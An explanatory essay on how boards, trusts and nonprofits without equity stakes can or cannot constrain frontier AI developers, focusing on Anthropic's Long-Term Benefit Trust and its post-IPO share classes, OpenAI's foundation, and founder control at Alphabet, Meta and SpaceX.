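# Can institutions without an equity stake constrain AI developers?

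## How companies are controlled, and what it means to govern one without a stake

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, which is very expensive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and had commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus. Investors who put in that much money normally get votes, but a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of its board. At its rival OpenAI, a nonprofit appoints the directors of the business. Both companies say the arrangement protects a public mission. People disagree about whether such a body can get a developer to do something its executives and investors do not want, and much of the dispute is about who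 has the power to remove whom.

### From a stockholder's vote to a model's release

An equity stake is a share of ownership that rises and falls in value with the company. It usually comes with control rights, such as the power to elect directors or approve a sale. In the simplest kind of company, each share carries one vote and an equal claim to the profits, so control is proportional to ownership.

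Stockholders control a company only indirectly, by electing a board of directors. The board hires the chief executive and can dismiss that person, and the chief executive and the staff decide which models to train and when to release them. Alphabet, the parent company of Google, elects its board in the ordinary way. Its stockholders elect all the directors every year and can remove any of them with or without cause, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, a candidate needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting. Besides the election of ten directors, the June 2026 ballot covered the company's accountants, 200 million more shares for a staff stock plan, an advisory vote on executives' pay, and proposals from stockholders. The board opposed all the stockholder proposals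 and put no question of its own about AI models on the ballot.

So whoever controls the election of directors is two steps away from a decision to release a model. They can replace the board, and the new board can replace the chief executive, but the model may already have been released by then. Some companies add a more direct check. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that at OpenAI an internal group assesses a model's risks, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether it is safe to release. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, can still halt the release. It is unclear from Anthropic's prospectus who has final authority over a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer such decisions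 to the board.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, the legal duty of directors or trustees to act with loyalty and care for the people or purpose they serve. In a conventional company, that mostly means the stockholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both PBCs. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this form permits directors to weigh the public interest against profit but does not make them directly accountable to anyone except stockholders. Becoming a PBC does not change who can dismiss the directors.

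A company can be controlled by a body that has no stockholders of its own, such as a nonprofit or a purpose trust. A nonprofit may earn money but may not distribute profits to owners. In the United States, a state's chief legal officer, the attorney general, supervises charities and can sue to enforce their purposes. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for named people, who can complain if the trustees do it badly. The trustees of a purpose trust work to advance a purpose, and because there are no named beneficiaries, it is harder to say who may take them to court.

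### Votes and profits can come apart

A company can write its charter so that some shares have more votes than others, or none. Founders often use this to keep control while selling most of the company. At Alphabet, Class B shares have ten votes each, Class A shares have one, and Class C shares have none, so Class C shareholders have a claim on the company's profits but no say in who runs it.

Anthropic has two classes of stock that separate voting power from economic rights almost completely. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a special class that lets it elect a majority of the directors but entitles it to no money. Another class, held mostly by strategic business partners, has the same economic rights as the ordinary shares but only the votes required by law.

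OpenAI shows that the size of a stake can be a poor guide to control. When the company finished restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the for-profit business, the nonprofit held 26%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit appoints the entire board, even though its stake is slightly smaller than Microsoft's.

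A disinterested overseer is a person or body with power over a company and no personal financial gain from its success. The LTBT's trustees are supposed to fit that description. The OpenAI nonprofit fits it less well, because it is a charity with both control rights and an equity stake in the company it governs. Its stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, and it also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. No individual may keep that money, but the nonprofit's own budget will depend heavily on how well the company does.

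### Who formally controls each developer in December 2026

OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the PBC that has run the business since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the two have the same mission. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. Critics of the restructuring at Not For Private Gain say that only the Foundation can appoint directors, but that others can also remove them. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, as ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported in June, so there is no public prospectus to check the company's account against. A memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general provides a better check. Stokel-Walker reports that it confirms the Foundation's authority to appoint and remove the whole board.

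Control of Anthropic is split. The trust elects and removes four of the seven directors. Under the terms Anthropic filed in October, before its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, a company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Mowshowitz concludes from the same filing that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. The trust therefore controls a majority of the board, but a large enough coalition can override that control.

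Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind the Gemini models, is part of Alphabet and has no outside overseer of this kind. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held 27.4% and 25.3% of Alphabet's votes in April 2026, according to Alphabet. Together they hold a majority of the votes with about 11% of the voting shares. Some stockholders have objected. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a proposal published by the investor network PRI, asked the board to move to one vote per share within seven years or another period it could justify. The founders can defeat any such proposal by voting against it together.

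Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, which calls him its "controlling shareholder" in its proxy statement (Meta, 2026). He holds nearly all of its Class B stock and about 61% of the votes, according to the Illinois State Treasurer (2026), who wrote to fellow stockholders in April to ask for voting results broken down by share class. The share counts in Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) support that figure. Meta has 342 million Class B shares with ten votes each and 2,196 million Class A shares with one vote each, so Class B holders have 60.9% of the votes with 13.5% of the stock.

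SpaceX acquired Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, on February 2, 2026, so Musk now controls xAI's models through his control of SpaceX. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share of the votes after the June listing at 82.3% if the banks selling the shares used their option to buy more, and SpaceX (2026) reported at the closing that they had done so in full. Class B stockholders also elect a majority of the board as a separate class, and Musk owns most of that stock. Nasdaq treats a company like this as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some governance rules. Anthropic has the same status.

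### Free of stockholders, free of the money, answerable to the public

All these structures weaken the ordinary investor, but they differ considerably. An overseer may be free of pressure from stockholders, meaning that investors cannot vote it out for lowering their returns. It may be free of financial interest, so that it gains nothing personally when the company does well. It may also be accountable to the public, meaning that somebody acting for the public can question it, sue it or replace it. If an overseer has one of these properties, we can infer little about whether it has the others.

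A founder with special votes controls the company, but he has a financial interest in it and other shareholders can't remove him. Before SpaceX listed, the overseers of several investment funds complained in a letter that only Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. He controls those votes, so "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself, as Fortune (2026) reported. He also owned 42% of the equity, which gave him a large financial interest in the company. Zuckerberg has a financial interest in Meta too, although his salary is $1 a year. Meta's compensation committee gave him no new stock in 2025 because it thought his existing holding already aligned his interests with those of other stockholders.

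One advantage of this freedom is that a founder who cannot be fired can hold back a profitable model, and investors can do little except sell their shares. But the same founder can also rush out a dangerous model, and people who object can do little to stop it.

The trustees at Anthropic are meant to have the first two kinds of freedom. Their accountability to the public is much weaker. Trustees elect their own successors, and the agreement that governs the trust is not public, as the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Holding stock without economic rights also doesn't make someone disinterested. The founders' special voting stock, like the trust's, has no economic rights, but the people who vote it are executives and co-founders whose own fortunes depend on the company.

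The OpenAI Foundation is more publicly accountable than the trust, since two attorneys general can supervise it, and OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with them before it could restructure. But the Foundation is less independent of the company's financial interests, because it holds a stake in OpenAI and most of its directors sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee.

### What an overseer needs

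Constraining a developer means getting it to do something costly that its executives and investors would not have chosen, such as delaying a release or dismissing a successful chief executive. An overseer needs four things at once: legal power, independence, information, and backing when someone resists its decision. Outsiders cannot easily verify that an overseer has them, because one that never intervenes may be useless, or may be so credible that executives avoid provoking it.

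A legal power has to apply to the decision that matters, and it has to work in time. The right to replace directors is strong but slow, while the SSC's right to halt a release applies much more directly. The people a power binds must also find it hard to remove. Accounts of Anthropic differ on this point. Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very hard to change without broad agreement among several parties, while Mowshowitz stresses that founders and employees can overrule the trust. Both can be right, because a coalition of founders and employees is hard for outsiders to assemble but might be fairly easy for the founders, whom the trust would most need to withstand.

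Independence requires more than having no financial stake. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, and people seldom choose overseers they expect to fight with. Frazier calls relying on five individuals "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, has a similar worry about OpenAI directors who serve on both boards. She told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," a concern that applies even if they own no stock.

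Even an overseer with power and good intentions can act only on what it knows, and most of that comes from the executives it oversees. A part-time director cannot easily tell a thorough safety evaluation from a hurried one unless somebody inside the company explains the difference. The public is in an even worse position, as Aprill notes that these companies have to disclose so little that it is hard to tell how well they are governed.

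Backing, meaning the support of staff and investors, is the easiest condition to overlook on paper. On November 17, 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do it, but most of the staff and the major investors wanted him back. Within four days he had returned, and most of the directors who voted to remove him were leaving. The directors needed engineers to stay and investors to keep funding the company, and a board can't compel either.

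## The case for separating control from profit, and the case against

The argument for giving control to people without a stake starts with limited liability. If a company causes a disaster, its stockholders can lose only the value of their shares, while other people can lose far more. Stockholders who care only about money will therefore count all the gains from a risky product and ignore most of the harm to other people, which economists call an externality. The problem is older than AI, and Strine (2025) points out in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* that society has long experience of companies developing technologies that could both improve lives and do massive harm.

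### A release worth $20 billion

Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model would earn its developer $20 billion and carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The company's shares are worth $1 trillion, so that is the most its stockholders can lose. Their expected loss is a thousandth of that, or $1 billion, which leaves them $19 billion ahead on average. The expected damage to everybody, stockholders included, is $50 billion, which exceeds the profit by $30 billion. A board that cares only about stockholders' returns would therefore approve a release that a board counting everyone's losses would refuse.

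The two boards would disagree about the release whenever the chance of disaster is between 0.04% and 2%. In that range, stockholders gain on average, but society as a whole loses.

The example leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. If that came to more than $30 billion, the release would be worth the risk, and an overseer who blocked it would be making an expensive mistake. The example also assumes that no regulator steps in. A court could make the company pay for the damage, but a company worth $1 trillion cannot pay $50 trillion. Somebody also has to estimate the risk, which the example puts at 1 in 1,000. Executives who want to release the model could honestly believe that the chance is 1 in 100,000, in which case both boards would approve the release.

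Removing the profit motive also doesn't give anyone a reason to be careful. A trustee with no shares gains nothing from the release, but personally bears almost none of the $50 trillion either. Trustees might instead be too cautious, because the public would blame them for a disaster but might never hear about the useful products they delayed. Gadinis (2026), in slides for a law class, says that with these structures "form widens the freedom to choose" but never guarantees the choice. The case for separation depends on overseers who care about the public, and owning no shares is weak evidence that they do.

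### If a rival would release anyway

Now suppose that a rival has an equally risky model and would take the same customers if the company held back. If the rival is certain to do this, restraint achieves nothing. The world faces the same 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and the rival's investors get the $20 billion. The benefit of restraint depends on how likely the rival is to fill the gap:

| Chance that a rival fills the gap | Expected damage prevented | Net benefit to society | Expected cost to the company's stockholders |
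|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50 billion | $30 billion | $19 billion |
| 50% | $25 billion | $15 billion | $19 billion |
| 90% | $5 billion | $3 billion | $19 billion |
| 100% | $0 | $0 | $19 billion |

The table is based on the assumption that the rival's model would replace the company's own. If the rival will release its model whatever the company does, and each model carries a separate risk, two releases roughly double the chance of disaster, and one company's restraint would still prevent almost $50 billion of expected damage. But if the danger is that criminals will get hold of a new capability, they need only one model that has it, and withholding another does little good. The table also leaves out the possibility that one company's pause allows time for safety work or leads the rival to pause too.

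The economists Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, raise the same difficulty using the example of two companies that sell an identical product. A company that chooses a cleaner but more expensive technology may lose the market to a dirty competitor, which might then do more damage than the first company would have. They ask whether it is acceptable to do bad things that others would do anyway, and leave the question open. They also find that when many companies compete and prices fall, stockholders can become more willing to choose the clean option, because they have less profit to give up. But this result assumes that the damage stays the same however much a company sells, which is hard to believe of AI models, since they can presumably do more harm the more people use them.

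### Trusting what outsiders cannot judge

Another argument is about trust. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) recounts what is still the leading economic theory of why nonprofit businesses exist, which the legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed in 1980. A patient in an emergency can't shop around for a hospital or easily judge the treatment. A for-profit hospital could cut corners and pass the savings to its owners, but a nonprofit hospital has no owners. The ban on distributing profits therefore reassures people who can't check the quality for themselves. Hansmann called the underlying problem contract failure.

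Hansmann's theory seems to fit AI developers only in part. The safety of a frontier model is at least as hard for an outsider to judge as a hospital's treatment, but Hansmann was explaining why customers trust a seller, and many of the people a dangerous model could hurt will never have bought anything from its developer. The ban on distributing profits also doesn't apply to the businesses themselves, since both OpenAI Group and Anthropic can pay profits to investors.

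Some scholars doubt the theory even for hospitals and colleges. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and argues that it is a mistake to compare what nonprofit and for-profit managers would personally gain from cheating. Hwang and Lund note that nonprofits also control companies that make beer, sweets and furniture, products that customers can judge for themselves.

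### Who watches the managers

Stockholders are a company's residual claimants, who get whatever is left after the company has paid everyone else. That gives them a reason to object when managers waste money. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, ask what happens when the people making decisions do not bear the financial consequences. They break a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and checking the results. They hypothesise that organisations run by such decision-makers survive by separating the people who approve and check decisions from those who propose them and carry them out.

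In a listed company, the board approves and checks managers' decisions, and the threat of a takeover helps discipline the board. If managers run the company badly, an outsider can buy enough shares to replace them. Nobody can take over a nonprofit this way, because it has no shares. Fama and Jensen think a nonprofit board made up of managers and experts chosen by those managers would give donors little protection against theft. They say this is why nonprofit boards usually contain few insiders and approve their own new members, and why board members tend to be substantial donors who serve without pay. Giving their own money or time shows other donors that they take the job seriously. The only exception Fama and Jensen know of is the Roman Catholic Church, where they suggest that priests' vows and lifetime contracts partly make up for the lack of such a board.

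AI developers do not fit this pattern well. Anthropic's founders picked trustees for their experience in fields such as AI safety and national security, not for their donations. The OpenAI Foundation's board has mostly the same members as the board it is supposed to check. Investors in both companies will watch for waste, but they have no financial reason to complain if trustees approve a dangerous model that is profitable. This weakens Fama and Jensen's objection as a warning about inefficiency but strengthens it as a warning that nobody will check whether the overseers are doing their job.

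Hwang and Lund reply that a shared purpose can partly replace monitoring, because it makes managers less likely to serve themselves and gives employees a common aim. They cite research finding that about 0.9% of American for-profit hospitals close each year, and that the rate for nonprofits is 0.7 percentage points lower. But a hospital can stay open without treating patients well, so this is better evidence of stability than of good conduct. The theory also assumes that people join for the purpose, which is harder to tell when the job comes with shares that could make them rich.

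Another objection is that a duty to many groups may not constrain directors in practice, because a director who has to weigh stockholders against employees, users and humanity can defend almost any decision as good for one of them. Hart and Zingales call it a legitimate worry that directors could pass off self-interest as ethics. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, looked at corporate leaders' incentives and concluded that relying on these leaders to protect groups other than stockholders is "inadequate and substantially counterproductive." In a newspaper article the next year, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) added that corporate leaders often use stakeholder language to persuade investors to leave them alone, and perhaps also to reduce the pressure for regulation. By contrast, a memorandum from the law firm Wachtell Lipton, *Professor Bebchuk’s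 Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020), insists on a pressing need to stop putting stockholders first.

Bebchuk and Tallarita wrote about ordinary companies, whose stockholders still elect the board. A trust that elects directors partly answers their objection, because those directors have someone other than investors to please. But it worsens the problem of insulation, since Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors.

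*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues that separating control from profit is dangerous. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, people whom investors did not choose can decide how much profit to give up. The only earlier case Fried and Reiter find of guardians with this power is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where they say the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. One ice-cream company is limited evidence about AI developers, but it does show that an overseer might fail by using its power badly, whereas most critics of these structures worry that the overseer will be too weak to use it at all.

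### Stockholders who want more than money

Hart and Zingales think stockholders care about more than returns, contrary to how they have been described so far. The people who ultimately own shares also buy fair trade coffee and electric cars, and it would be odd if they wanted their companies to care only about money. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should make money and leave ethical problems to individuals and governments. Hart and Zingales reply that this works only if someone else can undo the harm just as cheaply. Their example is a shop that sells the high-capacity magazines used in mass killings. Stopping the sales may do far more good than paying the profits to stockholders who then donate them to gun control campaigns. The same argument applies to a dangerous AI model, since no donation is likely to undo $50 trillion of damage.

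In their model each stockholder gives some weight, λ, to harm that falls on other people. A λ of 0 means ignoring the harm, and a λ of 1 means treating it like a loss of one's own. A stockholder votes for the clean option when

profit if clean > profit if dirty − λ × damage to others.

In the earlier example, withholding the model earns nothing. Releasing it brings stockholders an expected $19 billion and does an expected $49 billion of harm to everyone else. Stockholders will vote to withhold it if λ is above 19/49, or about 0.39. So if most of them cared about other people's losses only two-fifths as much as their own, they would make the same decision as a public-spirited overseer.

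Stockholders who care about consequences have less reason to withhold the model if a rival is likely to fill the gap. If that likelihood is 90%, withholding the model still costs them $19 billion but prevents only $4.9 billion of expected harm to others. Even with a λ of 1, they would not withhold it unless they also counted the rival's profit as a benefit to the world, as the table above does.

Hart and Zingales want boards to ask stockholders to vote on the broad outlines of company policy. They concede that voting may work badly if stockholders' ethical views differ too much. Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, so a poll there would mainly measure how much weight the founders themselves put on other people's welfare (λ).

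Self-interest can also make investors care about damage outside the company. Many people own a small part of nearly every listed company through index funds, and Hart and Zingales describe a body of research in which such investors want to maximise the total value of everything they own. Suppose that half of the $50 trillion of damage would fall on listed companies. An investor who owned the same small percentage of all of them would gain that percentage of $20 billion but expect to lose the same percentage of $25 billion, and so would oppose the release out of self-interest alone. The argument fails if share prices don't reflect most of the harm, and it is weak where founders with most of their wealth in one company control the votes. Managers who serve such investors may also stop competing with one another and exploit their joint monopoly power.

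### How a mission gives way to profit

A company can start with a mission and gradually abandon it. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift, and in their version it happens through takeovers. If a company gives up some profit to avoid polluting, a bidder who intends to pollute can offer more than the shares are worth under the current policy. Each small stockholder reasons that one person's shares won't decide the outcome, and that anyone who refuses may get a worse price later. So they all sell, even if most of them would have voted against the bid. Nobody has the same incentive to buy a polluting company and clean it up, because doing so at full price loses money. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that American law now makes such bids difficult, but they think some drift continues because many directors mistakenly believe they have a legal duty to maximise share value.

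A hostile bidder could not take over OpenAI or Anthropic in this way, because the votes that matter are not for sale on the market. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, attributes the pressure to "superstakeholders," employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in a company's future profits and whom the company can't do without. A startup can rarely afford to pay scarce engineers entirely in cash, so it gives them shares. They then stand to gain from riskier and more profitable choices, whereas staff on a plain salary tend to want a stable employer. In February 2024 OpenAI's employees were able to sell shares at a company valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft both invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, and Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if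 Microsoft cut it off.

If the chapter is right, the founders weakened stockholders and then gave the same profit motive to people with much more leverage. Its main example is the reversal of Altman's dismissal in 2023, although it describes its account of those events as speculative. Employees might also have backed Altman out of loyalty, or because they distrusted the board.

The chapter considers two ways to prevent this and finds problems with both. A company could give employees more shares when it meets safety goals, but someone has to measure safety, and such awards typically pay out after three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. The chapter suggests that a body like Anthropic's trust would be the most trustworthy judge. Alternatively, a company could pay staff in cash raised by issuing cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, but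 it would be hard to find enough lenders who will accept low returns for the sake of a mission. Anthropic's stock market listing could make employees more or less willing to accept a delayed release. Those who have sold their shares have less to lose from a delay, but those who keep them can see its cost in the share price the same day.

The chapter credits Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, with first applying the idea of amoral drift to AI companies. It also cites him when describing a pressure from outside the company. Investors who think the warnings about AI are overblown can put their money into a less careful competitor that promises higher returns. A careful company then has to become less careful or fall behind, even if its overseers and staff all believe in the mission. This argument depends on caution putting investors off. Anthropic's fundraising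 suggests that it doesn't have to, although those investors may have been attracted by the company's products rather than its caution.

Tallarita accepts that good corporate governance can help for a while, but he does not think it can replace public governance of catastrophic risk in the long run. Board Agenda reports his warning that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug." In the example of the $20 billion release, a government rule that bound every developer could stop the rival from filling the gap, which no trust or nonprofit can do by restraining its own company.

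## Choosing directors without owning the company: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic began planning in 2021 for outsiders to choose some of its directors. It wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its Series A, an early round of fundraising. The committee was not due to elect anyone until 2023, and Anthropic spent the time until then looking for weaknesses in the plan with help from law professors and corporate lawyers. The committee became the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised the company, presents the trust as an attempt to make AI development safer by changing who elects the board.

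The trustees choose directors and give advice but do not run Anthropic themselves, so they can affect what the company does only through the people they choose or persuade.

### The 2023 design

When Anthropic closed its Series C round in 2023, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust may hold. The stock let the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. It also entitled them to advance notice of certain actions by Anthropic that could significantly change the company.

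The number of board seats the trust could fill grew as time passed and as the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. Early on, the trust controlled one of five seats and expected eventually to control three, according to Pasricha's *The People With Power at AI Pioneer Anthropic*. The company argued that a young business often works best with simple governance, and that checks matter more as its effects on society grow. The company also said a slow start would give it time to correct mistakes in an untested structure. In the same deal, investors got a new board seat that they alone would elect.

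The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law, with the same purpose as the company. Its trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly strikes the balance expected of a public benefit corporation.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. Since then, the trustees have chosen new trustees themselves. They do so by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee, according to the final IPO prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms.

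Anthropic expected the trustees to concern themselves with rare events that have very large consequences, not ordinary commercial decisions. In one of its examples, the trust could ensure that executives have incentives to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to protect them from theft by a foreign government, even if a rival gets to market first. This power shapes executives' priorities over several years, and works quite differently from a power to halt a particular model.

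### What each share can do after the listing

Anthropic sold about $81 billion of stock to the public in November 2026, excluding the extra shares its banks could buy, and another $26 billion privately to seven technology companies. It now has five classes of stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains most of them, and Anthropic's October 26 filing describes the class for employees.

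| Class | Main holders | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Only what the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The LTBT | Electing and removing four of seven directors | No |
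| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

The founders' 50.1% applies in a separate election from the one that fills the trust's four seats. In September, Anthropic merged the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into a single share with the same rights.

Class F is also a single share, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. A majority of the founders has to agree on how to vote it. If they can't, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so a board candidate with 60% of the Class A votes also gets 60% of the Class F votes and wins. A deadlock among the founders would therefore let the Class A stockholders decide who fills three board seats.

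The founders' control does not depend on their wealth, since they could give away much more of it than they have pledged without losing any votes on the Class F share. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies that each founder owns roughly 1.4% and all seven own about 10%. At the offer price of $83 a share, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion. Every founder has pledged to give away 80% of it, which would leave each with about $4 billion at that price.

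Until the listing, common stockholders elected two directors and investors with preferred stock elected one, according to loops. In September, Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a special share for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. That share now decides all three seats, including the one Anthropic created in 2023 to guarantee investors a voice. The trust kept its four seats, but it now faces an organised majority on everything else.

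The largest outside investors have even less formal power than the public. According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock after the listing and Google 13.4%, and both hold Class N shares, which have no votes. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to voting Class A shares. Suppliers also have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner notes that these contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, but are not evidence that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company. A trustee worried about commercial pressure would still have to consider the contracts, because a supplier can make a delayed release expensive without having a vote.

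The founders' share lapses if their joint company has fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. The founders can also choose to end their control ten years after the listing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a TechCrunch report. The trust's share has no expiry date. Once the founders' share ends, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving for three years, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. Companies once used such staggered terms to fend off hostile takeovers, because a bidder cannot replace the whole board in one election.

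### The seat that employees can decide

The trust has less freedom over one of its four seats, which 凤凰网 reports is for a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of the company's employees. Zinner, working from the final prospectus, also finds an additional approval requirement for one of the trust's seats, so some version of the rule remained when Anthropic sold its shares. The employees presumably vote through the Class E stock.

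This narrow rule matters because the trust can fill three seats freely and the founders' share fills another three, so the designated director decides any vote on which the two groups disagree. If the committee and the employees both oppose the trust, it no longer has a reliable majority. This is probably why Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help.

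A founder also sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have independent directors handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee. The trust's control therefore let an executive join the committee that can challenge the trust. She may not have the votes to refuse a nominee by herself, and the committee can only refer the matter to the employees, not put its own candidate in the seat.

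The rule is sensible because trustees who know little about the company could otherwise quickly replace most of its board, and the staff might be the first to notice if this was a mistake. Anthropic's employees also know more than almost anyone else about how it tests its models. But they own shares and work for the executives whose decision is in dispute, and it is hard to predict whether their knowledge or their interests would influence them more.

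### A dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic's executives have decided to release a new model. The trustees think it could help somebody build a biological weapon, and they want to stop the release. The executives have heard their reasons and disagree.

The trustees cannot themselves order Anthropic to stop an activity. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic states in its prospectus that they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can give advice, but executives can ignore it. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions, but by Popular AI's account it can do so only through the board.

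So the trustees would ask the four directors they elected to put the release to a vote. Those directors do not have to obey. They have their own fiduciary duties, they will also hear the executives' case, and they may think the trustees are wrong. If all four agree with the trustees, they have a four-to-three majority. The board can then tell the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to hold the model back, and can dismiss him if he refuses. He and Daniela Amodei are also directors, so in this example two of the three votes against holding the model back would come from the managers who want to release it.

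The outcome depends heavily on the fourth seat:

| Directors who want to stop the release | Vote | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| All four whom the trust elected | 4–3 | The board can stop the release |
| Three, with the designated director opposed | 3–4 | The release goes ahead unless the trust can replace that director |
| Three, with one of the trust's seats vacant | 3–3 | The chief executive breaks the tie, if the rule from before the listing still applies |

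If some of the directors side with management, the trustees can dismiss them and elect others, and for three of the seats they need nobody's approval. The designated director is harder to remove. Disagreeing with the trustees about a model is not misconduct, so dismissing the director for it would be a removal without cause, which the nominating committee could refer to the employees. If the employees sided with the committee, the director would stay and the release would go ahead.

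The trustees may not have time for all this. They would have to find replacements willing to join a board during a dispute, brief them, and perhaps wait for thousands of employees to vote. The reported rule does not require management to hold the model back in the meantime. The trust's right to advance notice may not help much either. Before the listing, it covered events such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. If that means handing the model itself to another company, an ordinary release to customers would not trigger the right to notice.

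The founders cannot use their 50.1% to remove the trustees or fill the trust's seats. Investors can't either, and though they can sell their shares, they don't have the votes to change the board. Executives and staff could threaten to leave, as most of OpenAI's employees did in 2023. 凤凰网 observes that Anthropic's structure seems to turn this kind of employee power into a formal right. A formal vote would at least be slower and more orderly than a mass resignation, but those who lost it could still resign.

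The trust is therefore poorly suited to stopping one release at short notice. It is better suited to a disagreement that lasts months, in which the trustees can gradually elect directors who share their concerns and the chief executive knows that a hostile majority is coming. Even then, the trustees would need all four seats filled and some support inside the company.

### How the trust has used its seats

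The trust's first known appointment to the board was Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, in 2024. Luke Muehlhauser left the board at about the same time to focus on his work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to the announcement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from AI Lab Watch. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft finance chief and White House official, had joined by the spring of 2026. On April 14, 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board.

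That met the company's four-year promise more than a year early. The count is slightly uncertain because Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention the trust. loops infers that the trust must have chosen him, since no one else had a seat to fill. A staff chart that Palazzolo updated for The Information on May 18 shows all seven seats filled.

Kreps resigned four days later, on May 22, according to Kingston, a professor of business ethics who has followed the appointments. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. The trust had held its majority for 38 days when he left. The trust had not replaced him by October 7, when loops wrote that it should "get on filling that vacant seat," and 凤凰网 still counted one vacancy on the board at the end of October.

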